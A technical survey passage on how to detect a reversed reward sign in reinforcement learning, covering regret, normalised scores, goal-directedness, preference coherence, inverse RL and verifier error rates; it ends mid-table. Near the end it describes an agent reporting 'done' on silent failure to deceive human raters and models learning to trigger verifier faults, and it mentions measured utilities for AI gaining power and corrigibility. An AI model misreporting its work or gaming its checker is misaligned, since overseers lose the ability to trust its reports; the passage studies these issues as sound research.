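The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proves that the weights can be chosen symmetrically with respect to reward and punishment, and that any agent that ignores its rewards then scores 0. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that under such a measure, if an agent scores 0.3, the agent that behaves as though every reward had the opposite sign scores $-0.3$.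 So a symmetric average can detect a sign error in an agent that learns during the test, but not in a fixed policy.

Taking the worst case over such a set is no more informative, because the two regrets add up to 1 and the larger is always at least 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to prove that no policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret if the rewards it observes may be corrupted in any way. The proof pairs each environment with a twin in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same rewards in both and cannot tell them apart. Over $t$ steps, the true returns in the two environments add up to $t$. In one example, a house robot gets maximum reward for standing in the shower. The robot cannot tell whether the shower has broken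 its reward sensor or the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is corrupted.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a two-state version with two candidate rewards, one for being in each state. The best the agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half the attainable value whichever reward is true. So if a paper reports a worst-case normalised regret below 0.5, its set of candidate rewards cannot include both a reward and its negative.

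### Ratios and negative returns

Many papers report performance as a ratio to an expert's return. This ratio is misleading when returns are negative, as they often are in tasks that give a negative reward for each step. If an expert's return is $-100$ and a learner's is $-200$, the ratio is 2, which looks like twice the expert's performance although the learner did worse.

In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem in a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on planning and optimisation. When the aim is to minimise a cost, the score is the expert's cost divided by the agent's, so higher is better. Two of the tasks aim to maximise a cumulative return $R$, but the benchmark stores it as a cost, $C = -R$. Suppose the expert's return is 20% and the agent's is 10%. The stored costs are $-0.2$ and $-0.1$, so the usual formula would give the agent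 a score of 2, even though it earned half as much as the expert.

To avoid this, Wang and colleagues require both numbers to be positive before dividing. For these two tasks, they compare the final value of each unit invested, $1 + R$, which gives $1.1/1.2 \approx 0.92$. If that value is missing, zero or negative, they flag a scoring error.

Another safeguard is to divide by an absolute value. An early scoring rule in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a test platform built on Atari games, divides each score by the absolute value of a random agent's score. If the random agent scores $-100$ and a learner scores $-200$, they get $-1$ and $-2$, which is the right order. However, the result can become very large when the random score is close to zero. In the game Freeway, ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands. *R2R2* (2026) instead divides the improvement over a baseline algorithm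 by the absolute value of the baseline's return, then adds 1. With a baseline of $-100$, a return of $-200$ scores 0 and a return of $-50$ scores 1.5.

It is also common to subtract a random policy's score first. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{optimal} - \text{random}}.$$

The normalized score, (policy − random) / (optimal − random), handles negative returns as long as the optimal return is above the random one. However, if the same faulty code flips the sign of all three returns, the numerator and denominator both change sign and the ratio stays the same. The paper avoids that risk by using fixed reference returns. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they are about $-289$ for random and 10,574 for optimal, so a policy that earns 5,000 scores 0.49. If a bug reports its return as $-5{,}000$, the fixed references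 give $-0.43$, but remeasuring the references with the same bug would give 0.49.

Wen and colleagues use a similar ratio because the KL-limited regret is hard to compute. Their normalised drop ratio is

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the learned reward and $\pi^*$ is the one trained on the true reward. Reversing only the scoring reward leaves the ratio unchanged. The denominator alone would give the error away, since it would usually become negative, as though training on the true reward had made the model worse.

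They also used the drop ratio to study partial flips. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels randomly reversed, and each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine. A reward model's accuracy correlated with the drop ratio at 0.75 when the policy chose the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, and at 0.64 when reinforcement learning trained the policy. Models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses, so the share of reversed labels only roughly indicates the harm.

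*Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips the random-adjusted ratio to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 1,000, so a score of 0 means no better than chance. A policy that has learned to seek the worst outcomes gets the same 0 as one that has learned nothing.

The next table applies these measures to the policy trained on $K$. The expert always gives A, the random policy is uniform, and both stay fixed when the rewards change sign.

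| Measure | Correct signs | Training reward reversed | Scoring reward reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response given | B | D | B | D |
| Normalised regret | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Absolute gap to the expert | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Random-adjusted ratio | 0.33 | −1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Same ratio, clipped | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Regret averaged over $T$ and $-T$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

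All the measures except the last respond to a reversed training reward. Only normalised regret responds when the scoring reward alone is reversed. The gap and the ratio also detect the flip here when both rewards are reversed, but only because the expert's behaviour comes from outside the faulty code. An "expert" trained on $-T$ would also give D, so the gap and the ratio would have their perfect scores of 0 and 1.

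### Optimal-policy regret and worst-case regret

The regrets so far describe one trained policy. If that policy is optimal for the learned reward, its regret depends only on the response it chooses, so $L$ has zero optimal-policy regret despite misordering B and C. Averaging the regret in both directions, as Skalse and colleagues did in their experiments, still gives zero, because A is the best response under both rewards.

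Worst-case regret, which a sound distance limits, is stricter. It is the largest share of the true range that a switch from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ could lose when the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. The policies may be random, which matters in this example. Switching from B to C loses 2, but $L$ also gives a return of 1 to both "always C" and a policy that chooses A half the time and B half the time. Their true returns are $-1$ and 2, so switching from the mixed policy to "always C" loses 3, half the range.

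No permitted switch loses more. The loss in $T$ is the loss in $T - \tfrac12 L$ plus half the loss in $L$. The first part is at most 3, because $T - \tfrac12 L = (1.5, 1.5, -1.5, -1.5)$. The second part is never positive, because $\pi_2$ scores at least as high under $L$ as the policy it replaces. The worst-case regret of $L$ is therefore 0.5. The table also includes $M = (1, -3, 3, -1)$, which has zero correlation with $T$.

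| Learned reward | Top response | Optimal-policy regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| $-L$ | D | 1 | 1 |
| $M$ | C | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| $-M$ | B | 0.33 | 1 |

Both forms of regret detect the reversal of $L$, but they differ on which sign of $M$ is better. $-M$ ranks B highest, and B is a decent response, so $-M$ has lower optimal-policy regret than $M$. But $-M$ also ranks D above A, so switching from the best response (A) to the worst (D) would be an improvement under $-M$.

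Worst-case regret is 1 whenever the learned reward scores the worst policy at least as high as the best one. For any reward, either it or its negative must do this, so at least one of the two has a worst-case regret of 1. A value below 1 therefore shows that the learned reward at least ranks the best policy above the worst, provided the scoring reward has the right sign. A value of 1 does not prove a reversal, because a reward that gives every response the same score also gets 1.

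Unlike optimal-policy regret, worst-case regret stays the same when both rewards change sign. The flip only swaps the roles of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, so the same pairs of policies produce the same losses.

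## Summaries of an agent's behaviour

Regret scores a policy against a reward chosen in advance. Other statistics measure properties of the behaviour itself, such as how purposeful it looks or how consistent the agent's preferences are. Many of these statistics are the same for an agent that seeks a goal and one that avoids it just as reliably.

### Goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how well a policy's choices fit the hypothesis that the agent is optimising a utility function $U$, which serves here as the reward.

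The hypothesis has to allow for agents that are only partly competent. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision among $n$ actions, this gives the family of soft-optimal policies

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ plays the same role as $1/b$ in KL-penalised training from a uniform starting policy. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more often. Some policies do worse than random choice, so the family also needs negative values of $\beta$, which favour actions with low utility.

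MEG is the average log probability that the best-fitting member of the family gives to the agent's actual choices, minus the figure for a random guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{d\sim\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d) - \log\tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The measure is 0 for a uniformly random policy and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when the policy is uniquely best or uniquely worst. In tasks with several steps, the gains add up over the decisions.

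The paper's main example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. Let $U$ be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and $-1$ if it doesn't. The soft-optimal policy then goes to the cheese with probability $\sigma(2\beta)$, which is 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$ under this policy and $\log\tfrac12 \approx -0.69$ under a random guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19.

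Suppose instead that cheese is bad, so $U$ is $-1$ with cheese and 1 without. Setting $\beta = -\log 2$ gives the same predictions, and the score is again 0.19.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing $U$ with $aU + c$, for any nonzero $a$, leaves MEG unchanged. The policies that reach an expected utility of $u$ under the old function are exactly those that reach $au + c$ under the new one, so the most random policy among them is the same. The family therefore contains the same policies, with different utility levels attached, and the best fit within it is equally good. When $a = -1$, the levels run in the opposite order.

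There is a good reason to want invariance under positive rescaling. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, a mouse that always reaches the cheese would have an average log probability of $-0.13$ under $U$ and $-0.018$ under $2U$, so it would look more goal-directed towards the doubled utility. Letting $\beta$ vary solves this problem, even if $\beta$ can only be zero or positive. With that restriction, the original mouse would score 0.19 when cheese is good and 0 when it is bad. The restricted measure would respond to a reversal, but like the NPEC distance it would give a reversed agent the same value as a random one.

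MacDermott and colleagues defend the unsigned score by arguing that MEG measures how likely a policy's performance is to be an accident. A mouse that avoids cheese four times out of five is no more likely to be wandering at random than one that finds it four times out of five. This defence is reasonable if the question is whether a system has goals at all, but an unsigned score can't show whether the system is pursuing something or avoiding it.

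They also describe a signed variant, though they don't use it in the paper:

$$\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U]\big)\cdot \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

The mouse's expected utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ when cheese is good and $-0.6$ when it is bad, while a random mouse gets 0 either way. The signed scores are therefore 0.19 and $-0.19$. The sign always matches that of the best-fitting $\beta$, so reporting $\beta$ next to the unsigned score gives the same information. The signed score still fails to detect a joint flip. If the same bug reverses both the training reward and the utility used for scoring, the mouse learns to avoid cheese, the scoring code counts this as success, and the signed score is 0.19.

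Comparing a language model with random choice can give the wrong sign, because a model that picked its words at random would write gibberish. Suppose four responses, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of $(3, 1, -1, -30)$, and D is gibberish. The starting model gives A, B and C about a third of the time each and D once in a billion, for a mean reward of 1. Training it on the reversed reward with $b = 2$ makes it produce mostly C and lowers the mean to about $-0.27$. A uniformly random policy has a mean of $-6.75$, so the reversed model's signed score is positive. Comparing the reversed model with the starting model instead would give the correct sign.

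Reversing the reward that trains a policy can change even the unsigned score, because it changes the policy. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal in a small grid world with a cliff from one square to four, the optimal policy's MEG for its own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. They explain that more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. Reversing a reward can also make it easier to do well. If one response out of four earns 3 and the others earn 0, the best policy always gives that response and has a MEG of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Under the reversed reward, a policy only has to avoid that response, and one that picks evenly among the other three has a MEG of only $\log\tfrac43 \approx 0.29$.

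### Entropy and distance from the starting model

Developers often track two simpler numbers during training, the policy's entropy and its KL divergence from the starting model. Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is high when a policy spreads its probability across many responses and zero when it always gives the same one. If the starting model gives the four responses equal probability, the KL divergence is $\log 4$ minus the entropy.

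The table gives both numbers for the optimal policy of KL-penalised training, first on a reward and then on its reversal.

| Rewards | $b$ | Entropy, correct | Entropy, reversed | KL, correct | KL, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The first row is the true reward $T$. Reversing it only reorders the four rewards, so the trained policy has the same four probabilities in a different order. Its entropy is therefore unchanged. The rewards in the second row are lopsided. Training on the correct reward gives A 87% of the time, while training on the reversed reward nearly eliminates A and gives each of the other responses about 33% of the time, so the entropy is higher.

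Entropy and KL are therefore sign-blind only when the rewards are symmetric. For large $b$, the KL is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{2b^2} + \frac{m_3}{3b^3},$$

where $m_3$ is the average cubed deviation of the reward from its mean, and both averages are over the starting model's responses. A reversal leaves the variance alone and changes the sign of $m_3$. If the rewards have a long tail on the high side, as scores from reward models often do, reversing them will tend to lower the KL.

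This effect is hard to use as a check because a KL of 0.22 can have other causes. Training on the correct lopsided reward with $b \approx 2.2$ instead of 1 gives the same KL and entropy, but the policy then gives A 56% of the time instead of less than 2%. A modest KL shows that the policy has stayed close to the starting model, but not which responses it has moved towards. OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 presumably also stayed close to its starting model.

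### Coherent preferences

Another way to summarise an agent's behaviour is to ask it many questions about what it prefers and check whether the answers are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models. Each question asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, from a set of 500 written outcomes such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%.

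They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ is a normally distributed random number with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. To compare $x$ with $y$, they divide the difference in means by its standard deviation,

$$z_{xy} = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The language model then prefers $x$ with probability $\Phi(z_{xy})$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z_{xy}$. A good fit means that the preferences are coherent, in that a single ranking explains most of the answers. Larger models had a better fit and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices with equal odds would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%.

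Reversing every preference changes neither result. Each cycle remains a cycle in the opposite direction. The fit stays the same because negating every mean turns $\Phi(z_{xy})$ into $1 - \Phi(z_{xy})$, which is the probability the reversed answers require. A model that ranked every outcome from worst to best would therefore be as coherent as one with the opposite ranking.

Most of the paper's other tests of structure also give the same result when the utilities are negated. One measures the gap between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its possible results, and negating all the utilities doesn't change the size of that gap. Another tests whether a model values some situations because of what they lead to. It uses 20 small scenarios with known chances of a good or bad ending, and fits a reward for the endings that best explains the model's utilities. Negating that reward explains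 the negated utilities equally well. The fit did become much worse when Mazeika and colleagues made the chances unrealistic, for example by having hard work make a promotion less likely. The test can therefore show that a model's preferences reflect how the world works, but not that it prefers the good endings.

Even results about particular values can fail to detect a flipped sign. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of $N$ units of a good $X$ with the curve $a_X \ln N + b_X$, then calculate how many units of one good a model values as much as a given amount of another. From these exchange rates they conclude that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. Negating every utility doesn't change which amounts are equal in value, so the exchange rates would be the same if the model preferred fewer lives to more, although the sign of $a_X$ would distinguish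 the two cases.

| Quantity in *Utility Engineering* | Effect of reversing every stated preference |
|---|---|
| Share of triples that form a cycle | None |
| Average confidence of the preferences | None |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities | None |
| Gap between a gamble's utility and its expected utility | None |
| Exchange rates between goods | None |
| Delayed sum worth the same as $1,000 now | None |
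| Similarity to another model's utilities | Changes sign |
| Correlation of utility with power gained by the AI | Changes sign |
| Correlation behind the corrigibility score | Changes sign |

The last three quantities change under a reversal because each compares the utilities with something that the reversal does not affect. For example, larger models tended to give low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, and a reversal would give those outcomes high utility. The corrigibility score correlates a model's utility for having one of its preferences changed with the strength of that preference, and a reversal changes the utility but not the strength.

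Similarity between models may be the most practical of these checks, since models' utilities grew more alike as the models got larger. A large model with a strongly negative similarity to its peers would be suspicious. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model imitate American politicians, even the lowest correlation, between Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, was positive, at 0.13.

Another measure is how often a model's answer to an open question, such as which painting it would save from a fire, was the option with the highest fitted utility. This share was above 60% for the largest models. It would drop sharply if a bug reversed only the answers to the two-option questions, but not if the model itself had reversed preferences and acted on them.

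Coherence scores are better at detecting a partial flip than a complete one. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders, because a model with no real preference often answers "A" every time, and averaging over the orders counts such answers as a tie. If the code failed to swap the labels back for the second order, a firm preference for $x$ would count once for $x$ and once for $y$ and look like a tie, while a habit of answering "A" would look like a firm preference. The utilities would fit badly, and somebody would probably investigate. If the code misread the labels in both orders, every preference would be reversed, and the utilities would fit as well as they would with the correct labels.

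*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that a rational agent need not be coherent and that coherence alone is uninformative. The second claim clearly holds for the sign of a reward, since an agent can be equally coherent whether it maximises the reward or its negative.

### Reward and planner

Inverse reinforcement learning goes further than these summaries by trying to recover the reward that explains an agent's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it together with a similar field in economics. Both fields assume that people act to maximise an expected reward, and in both, many rewards can explain the same choices.

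Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward and the planner $p$ is the process that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

For any planner $p$, they define a negative planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Giving the negative planner the negative reward yields

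$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

An agent that maximises $R$ therefore behaves exactly like one that minimises $-R$. In the four-response example, an agent that maximises $T$ and one that minimises $-T$ both always answer A. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour in every situation, including unobserved ones, so observing more behaviour can't distinguish them.

Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes two minus signs, which add only a few symbols to the program in any reasonable programming language. Negating both again restores the original pair, so neither pair's shortest program can be much longer than the other's.

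A small difference in length could still matter. A common way to formalise the preference for simplicity is to halve a theory's prior probability for every extra bit, so a pair that is 5 bits longer starts out 32 times less likely. But the shorter description may have the wrong sign. Engineers often write an objective as a cost, and a program that minimises travel time may be a little shorter than one that maximises negative travel time. Someone who read travel time in the shorter program as a reward would wrongly conclude that the driver prefers longer journeys.

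A pair of cancelling minus signs matters for preferences because the plan is usually to keep $R$, discard the human planner and let a more capable machine maximise $R$. The signs no longer cancel once $-R$ has been separated from $-p$. One might object that this argument proves too much, since the same pair can be added to any theory in physics without making physics impossible. But a physical theory with two extra minus signs makes the same predictions, so it hardly matters which version a physicist uses.

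The reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, were divided about its wider claims. One reviewer complained that an early draft did not justify the key assumption that a reasonable account of human biases is complex even for someone who already knows the human's policy, but found a later explanation convincing. That assumption supports a separate claim, that simplicity favours absurd explanations over reasonable ones. The result about reversed rewards needs only the two minus signs, which add little complexity. Another reviewer pointed out that existing methods often perform well without recovering the true reward, which is a fair point about methods that build in a competent planner.

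Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the agent might reveal the sign of its reward. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only to one unlikely hand. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and believe, judging by the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, judging by his confidence, that he is ahead. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

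Both versions of Alice are rational. The different belief about Bob's hand offsets the flipped reward sign, as the second minus sign would. If an observer could read the procedure in her head and see that it calls when the cards give her more than a 50% chance of winning, that would be evidence that she wants money. This works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, which is much harder to establish in a brain or a neural network than in a program with labelled variables.

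### Assuming better than chance

The usual remedy is to assume that the agent does better than chance. In terms of the soft-optimal family, this means that $\beta$ is positive. For a single decision, the formula for $\pi_\beta$ gives

$$R(x) - R(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Suppose that an agent follows a soft-optimal policy for $T$ with $\beta = 0.5$, giving response A 64% of the time and response D 3% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of the unrounded proportions is 3, and dividing by $\beta$ gives A a reward 6 higher than D's. If we assumed $\beta = -0.5$ instead, the same proportions would give A a reward 6 lower than D's. Changing the size of $\beta$ only rescales the recovered reward, but changing its sign reverses the order of the responses.

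*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups rewards by whether they produce the same soft-optimal policy, because a learner that assumes soft-optimal behaviour cannot tell apart rewards in the same group. In tasks with several steps, such behaviour in one environment generally leaves more than a constant in the reward undetermined. Rawat and Rust discuss a stronger result, that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

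A second environment does not help determine the sign of the utility $U$ if the sign of $\beta$ is unknown. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying $\beta$ by a number changes a soft-optimal policy in the same way as multiplying $U$ by that number. The pairs $(\beta, U)$ and $(-\beta, -U)$ therefore give identical policies in every environment, so the sign in the identification results comes from an assumption rather than the data.

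The assumption that an agent does better than random is safe in many applications. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google trained on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer. It improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most drivers choose routes that are better than random, and with a reversed reward the system would have recommended slow and unpleasant ones.

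Armstrong and Mindermann think that the usual model of noisy but rational choice is too strong for people in general, because human mistakes are often systematic. Under this model, a person who keeps making the same mistake will appear to want its result. They similarly criticise economists who infer preferences directly from choices, because someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

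Suppose the mouse in the example likes cheese but confuses left and right, so it walks away from the cheese with probability 0.8. An observer who assumes that $\beta$ is positive will conclude that the mouse dislikes cheese. The signed version of MEG is $-0.19$ for a utility that counts cheese as good, the same as it would be for a mouse that hates cheese. A negative signed score could therefore come from a reversed goal or a false belief.

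Assuming a positive $\beta$ is easier to defend for an agent that developers have trained themselves. If training worked, the policy does better than chance on the reward the code used, whatever its sign. If the code flipped the sign, a reward inferred from the policy with positive $\beta$ should therefore correlate negatively with the intended reward. This check fails if training barely changed the policy, or if the starting model already had strong preferences that the calculation attributes to the reward.

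A weaker assumption is that the agent loses at most $t$ compared with the best policy. Lazzati and Metelli list this condition among several kinds of evidence about a reward, each of which leaves a set of possible rewards. The condition excludes a reversed reward only if the agent's loss under it exceeds $t$. An agent that always answers A loses nothing under $T$ and 6 under $-T$, but only 0.6 under $-0.1\,T$, so if $t$ is 0.6, this scaled-down reversal remains possible. Setting the limit as a share of the reward's range avoids the problem, because by the complement rule a limit below one half can never allow both a reward and its reversal.

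If the evidence is consistent with both signs, Lazzati and Metelli's approach is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. When $T$ and $-T$ are the only candidates, one such policy picks each of the four responses with equal probability, since its normalised regret is 0.5 under both.

Even a competent and honest human's comparisons may not determine the reward's sign if the human doesn't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies people who compare an agent's actions from incomplete observations. In one of its examples, whatever the true reward is, the comparisons are consistent with a reward that ranks a certain action highest, so training may select that action even if it is the worst. As a simple case, suppose an agent reports "done" both when its program works and when it has silently failed, and the human considers the two equally likely.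 The human's comparisons then determine only the average reward of the two outcomes. If that average is 0, a reward of 1 for working and $-1$ for failing fits the comparisons as well as $-1$ for working and 1 for failing.

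## What a training run shows about the sign of its reward

A gain in a trained model's performance is evidence that its reward had the correct sign only if the same model would probably not have made that gain with a meaningless or reversed reward. Developers usually conclude from a gain that the sign was correct, and they are often right, but in 2025 researchers raised a model's score on a maths test by 21.4 percentage points with randomly assigned rewards. Theory and experiments on verifiers, which mark each answer right or wrong, now give some idea of what meaningless and reversed rewards do.

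### Random errors and Youden's J

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Call the rates of these errors $e_+$ and $e_-$, and suppose that the errors are random, so that they depend only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1 - e_-$, and a wrong one earns $e_+$. The difference is

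$$\text{Youden's } J = 1 - e_+ - e_-,$$

a statistic that dates from 1950. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that tosses a coin and $-1$ for one that marks everything backwards.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the model answers each prompt several times. If the model is wrong with probability $p$, the group's average reward is about $(1-p)(1-e_-) + p\,e_+$, and subtracting this from each answer's reward leaves expected advantages of

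$$\text{right: } \; p \cdot \text{Youden's } J, \qquad \text{wrong: } \; -(1-p)\cdot\text{Youden's } J.$$

Random errors therefore scale the learning signal by Youden's J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives a similar derivation. If Youden's J is negative, right answers have negative advantages on average, so training suppresses them.

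Inverting a verifier negates Youden's J. The inverted verifier accepts right answers at the rate $e_-$ and wrong ones at the rate $1 - e_+$, so its J is $e_- - (1 - e_+) = -(1 - e_+ - e_-)$. Flipping a random share $f$ of the marks multiplies J by $(1-f) - f = 1 - 2f$, the same factor that applied to the correlation between a reward and its partly negated copy. For a perfect verifier, flipping 10% of the marks gives a J of 0.8, flipping 40% gives 0.2, and flipping 90% gives $-0.8$.

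Accuracy is a poor substitute for Youden's J when most answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 10% of problems right, and its verifier accepts 10% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. The verifier is 81% accurate because it rejects most of the wrong answers, but its J is $-0.01$.

Verifiers in normal use have a Youden's J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its J was about 0.50.

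### Improvement, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the share of wrong answers changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, they obtain

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\text{Youden's } J}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides every advantage. Everything on the right except Youden's J is positive, so its sign decides the direction. When it is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, accuracy only drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Inverting the verifier leaves $\sigma(p)$ unchanged, so accuracy would initially fall at exactly the speed at which it would have risen.

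The theory implies that random errors change how long training takes but not where it ends, as long as Youden's J is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. (Their formula for the ratio of speeds has $1/J$ where it should have $J$, but the estimate is correct.) The delay can grow late in training, because the error rate eventually falls as $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier but only as $1/t$ with any random false negatives.

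The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used unit tests to get the true marks, then flipped some of those marks at random. Each run used 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps with no KL penalty. The table gives the average of five runs on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of those problems.

| Youden's J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change in points |
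|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of each result matches the theory. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would have caught up with the perfect one. The collapse is surprisingly large, since a Youden's J of $-0.1$ should produce slow change. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it wrote more answers that exceeded the length limit, and the software gave those a reward of zero even when they would have been right. That would push Youden's J further below zero.

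The two rows with a Youden's J of 0.3 show that the type of error matters too. At the start, the model is wrong about 87% of the time, so a verifier with 70% false positives accepts most answers, and $\sigma$ is about 0.44. A verifier with 70% false negatives accepts very few, and $\sigma$ is about 0.19. Dividing by the smaller $\sigma$ makes the initial learning signal more than twice as strong, which is consistent with the better result for false negatives.

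### The effect of a KL penalty

A KL penalty turns the sharp boundary at zero into a gradual change. Rad and colleagues prove that accuracy then settles at a level above the starting model's if Youden's J is positive, at the same level if it is zero, and below it if it is negative. The exact solution for KL-penalised training from the first section, applied to the average reward, gives a simple version of this result. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $\exp(\text{Youden's } J / b)$, where $b$ is the price of moving away from the starting model. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy, the final accuracy is:

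| Youden's J | Final accuracy, $b = 0.5$ | Final accuracy, $b = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 21% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −0.2 | 14% | 19% |
| −1 | 3% | 17% |

With a penalty, random errors in the reward slow training and also lower the final accuracy, and longer training cannot recover the loss. A strong penalty can also hide a complete inversion of the reward by keeping the fall in accuracy small. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a fall from 20% to 17% could easily be chance.

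### Where Youden's J does not predict the outcome

In a 2025 experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every answer to an affected question got the wrong mark. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no flips. The verifier's Youden's J was 1 on the unflipped questions and −1 on the flipped ones, for an average of 0.2. The correct rewards evidently outweighed the flipped ones. With 50% of questions flipped, the model did not learn, as the theory predicts.

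Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward was flipped on only 30% of questions, although an average Youden's J of 0.4 predicts slower learning, not collapse. So a positive average J does not guarantee improvement, even when the flipped questions are chosen at random.

The theory has a larger gap when a model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums such as $332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756$, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. The scores are percentages of new problems solved on a single attempt.

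| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
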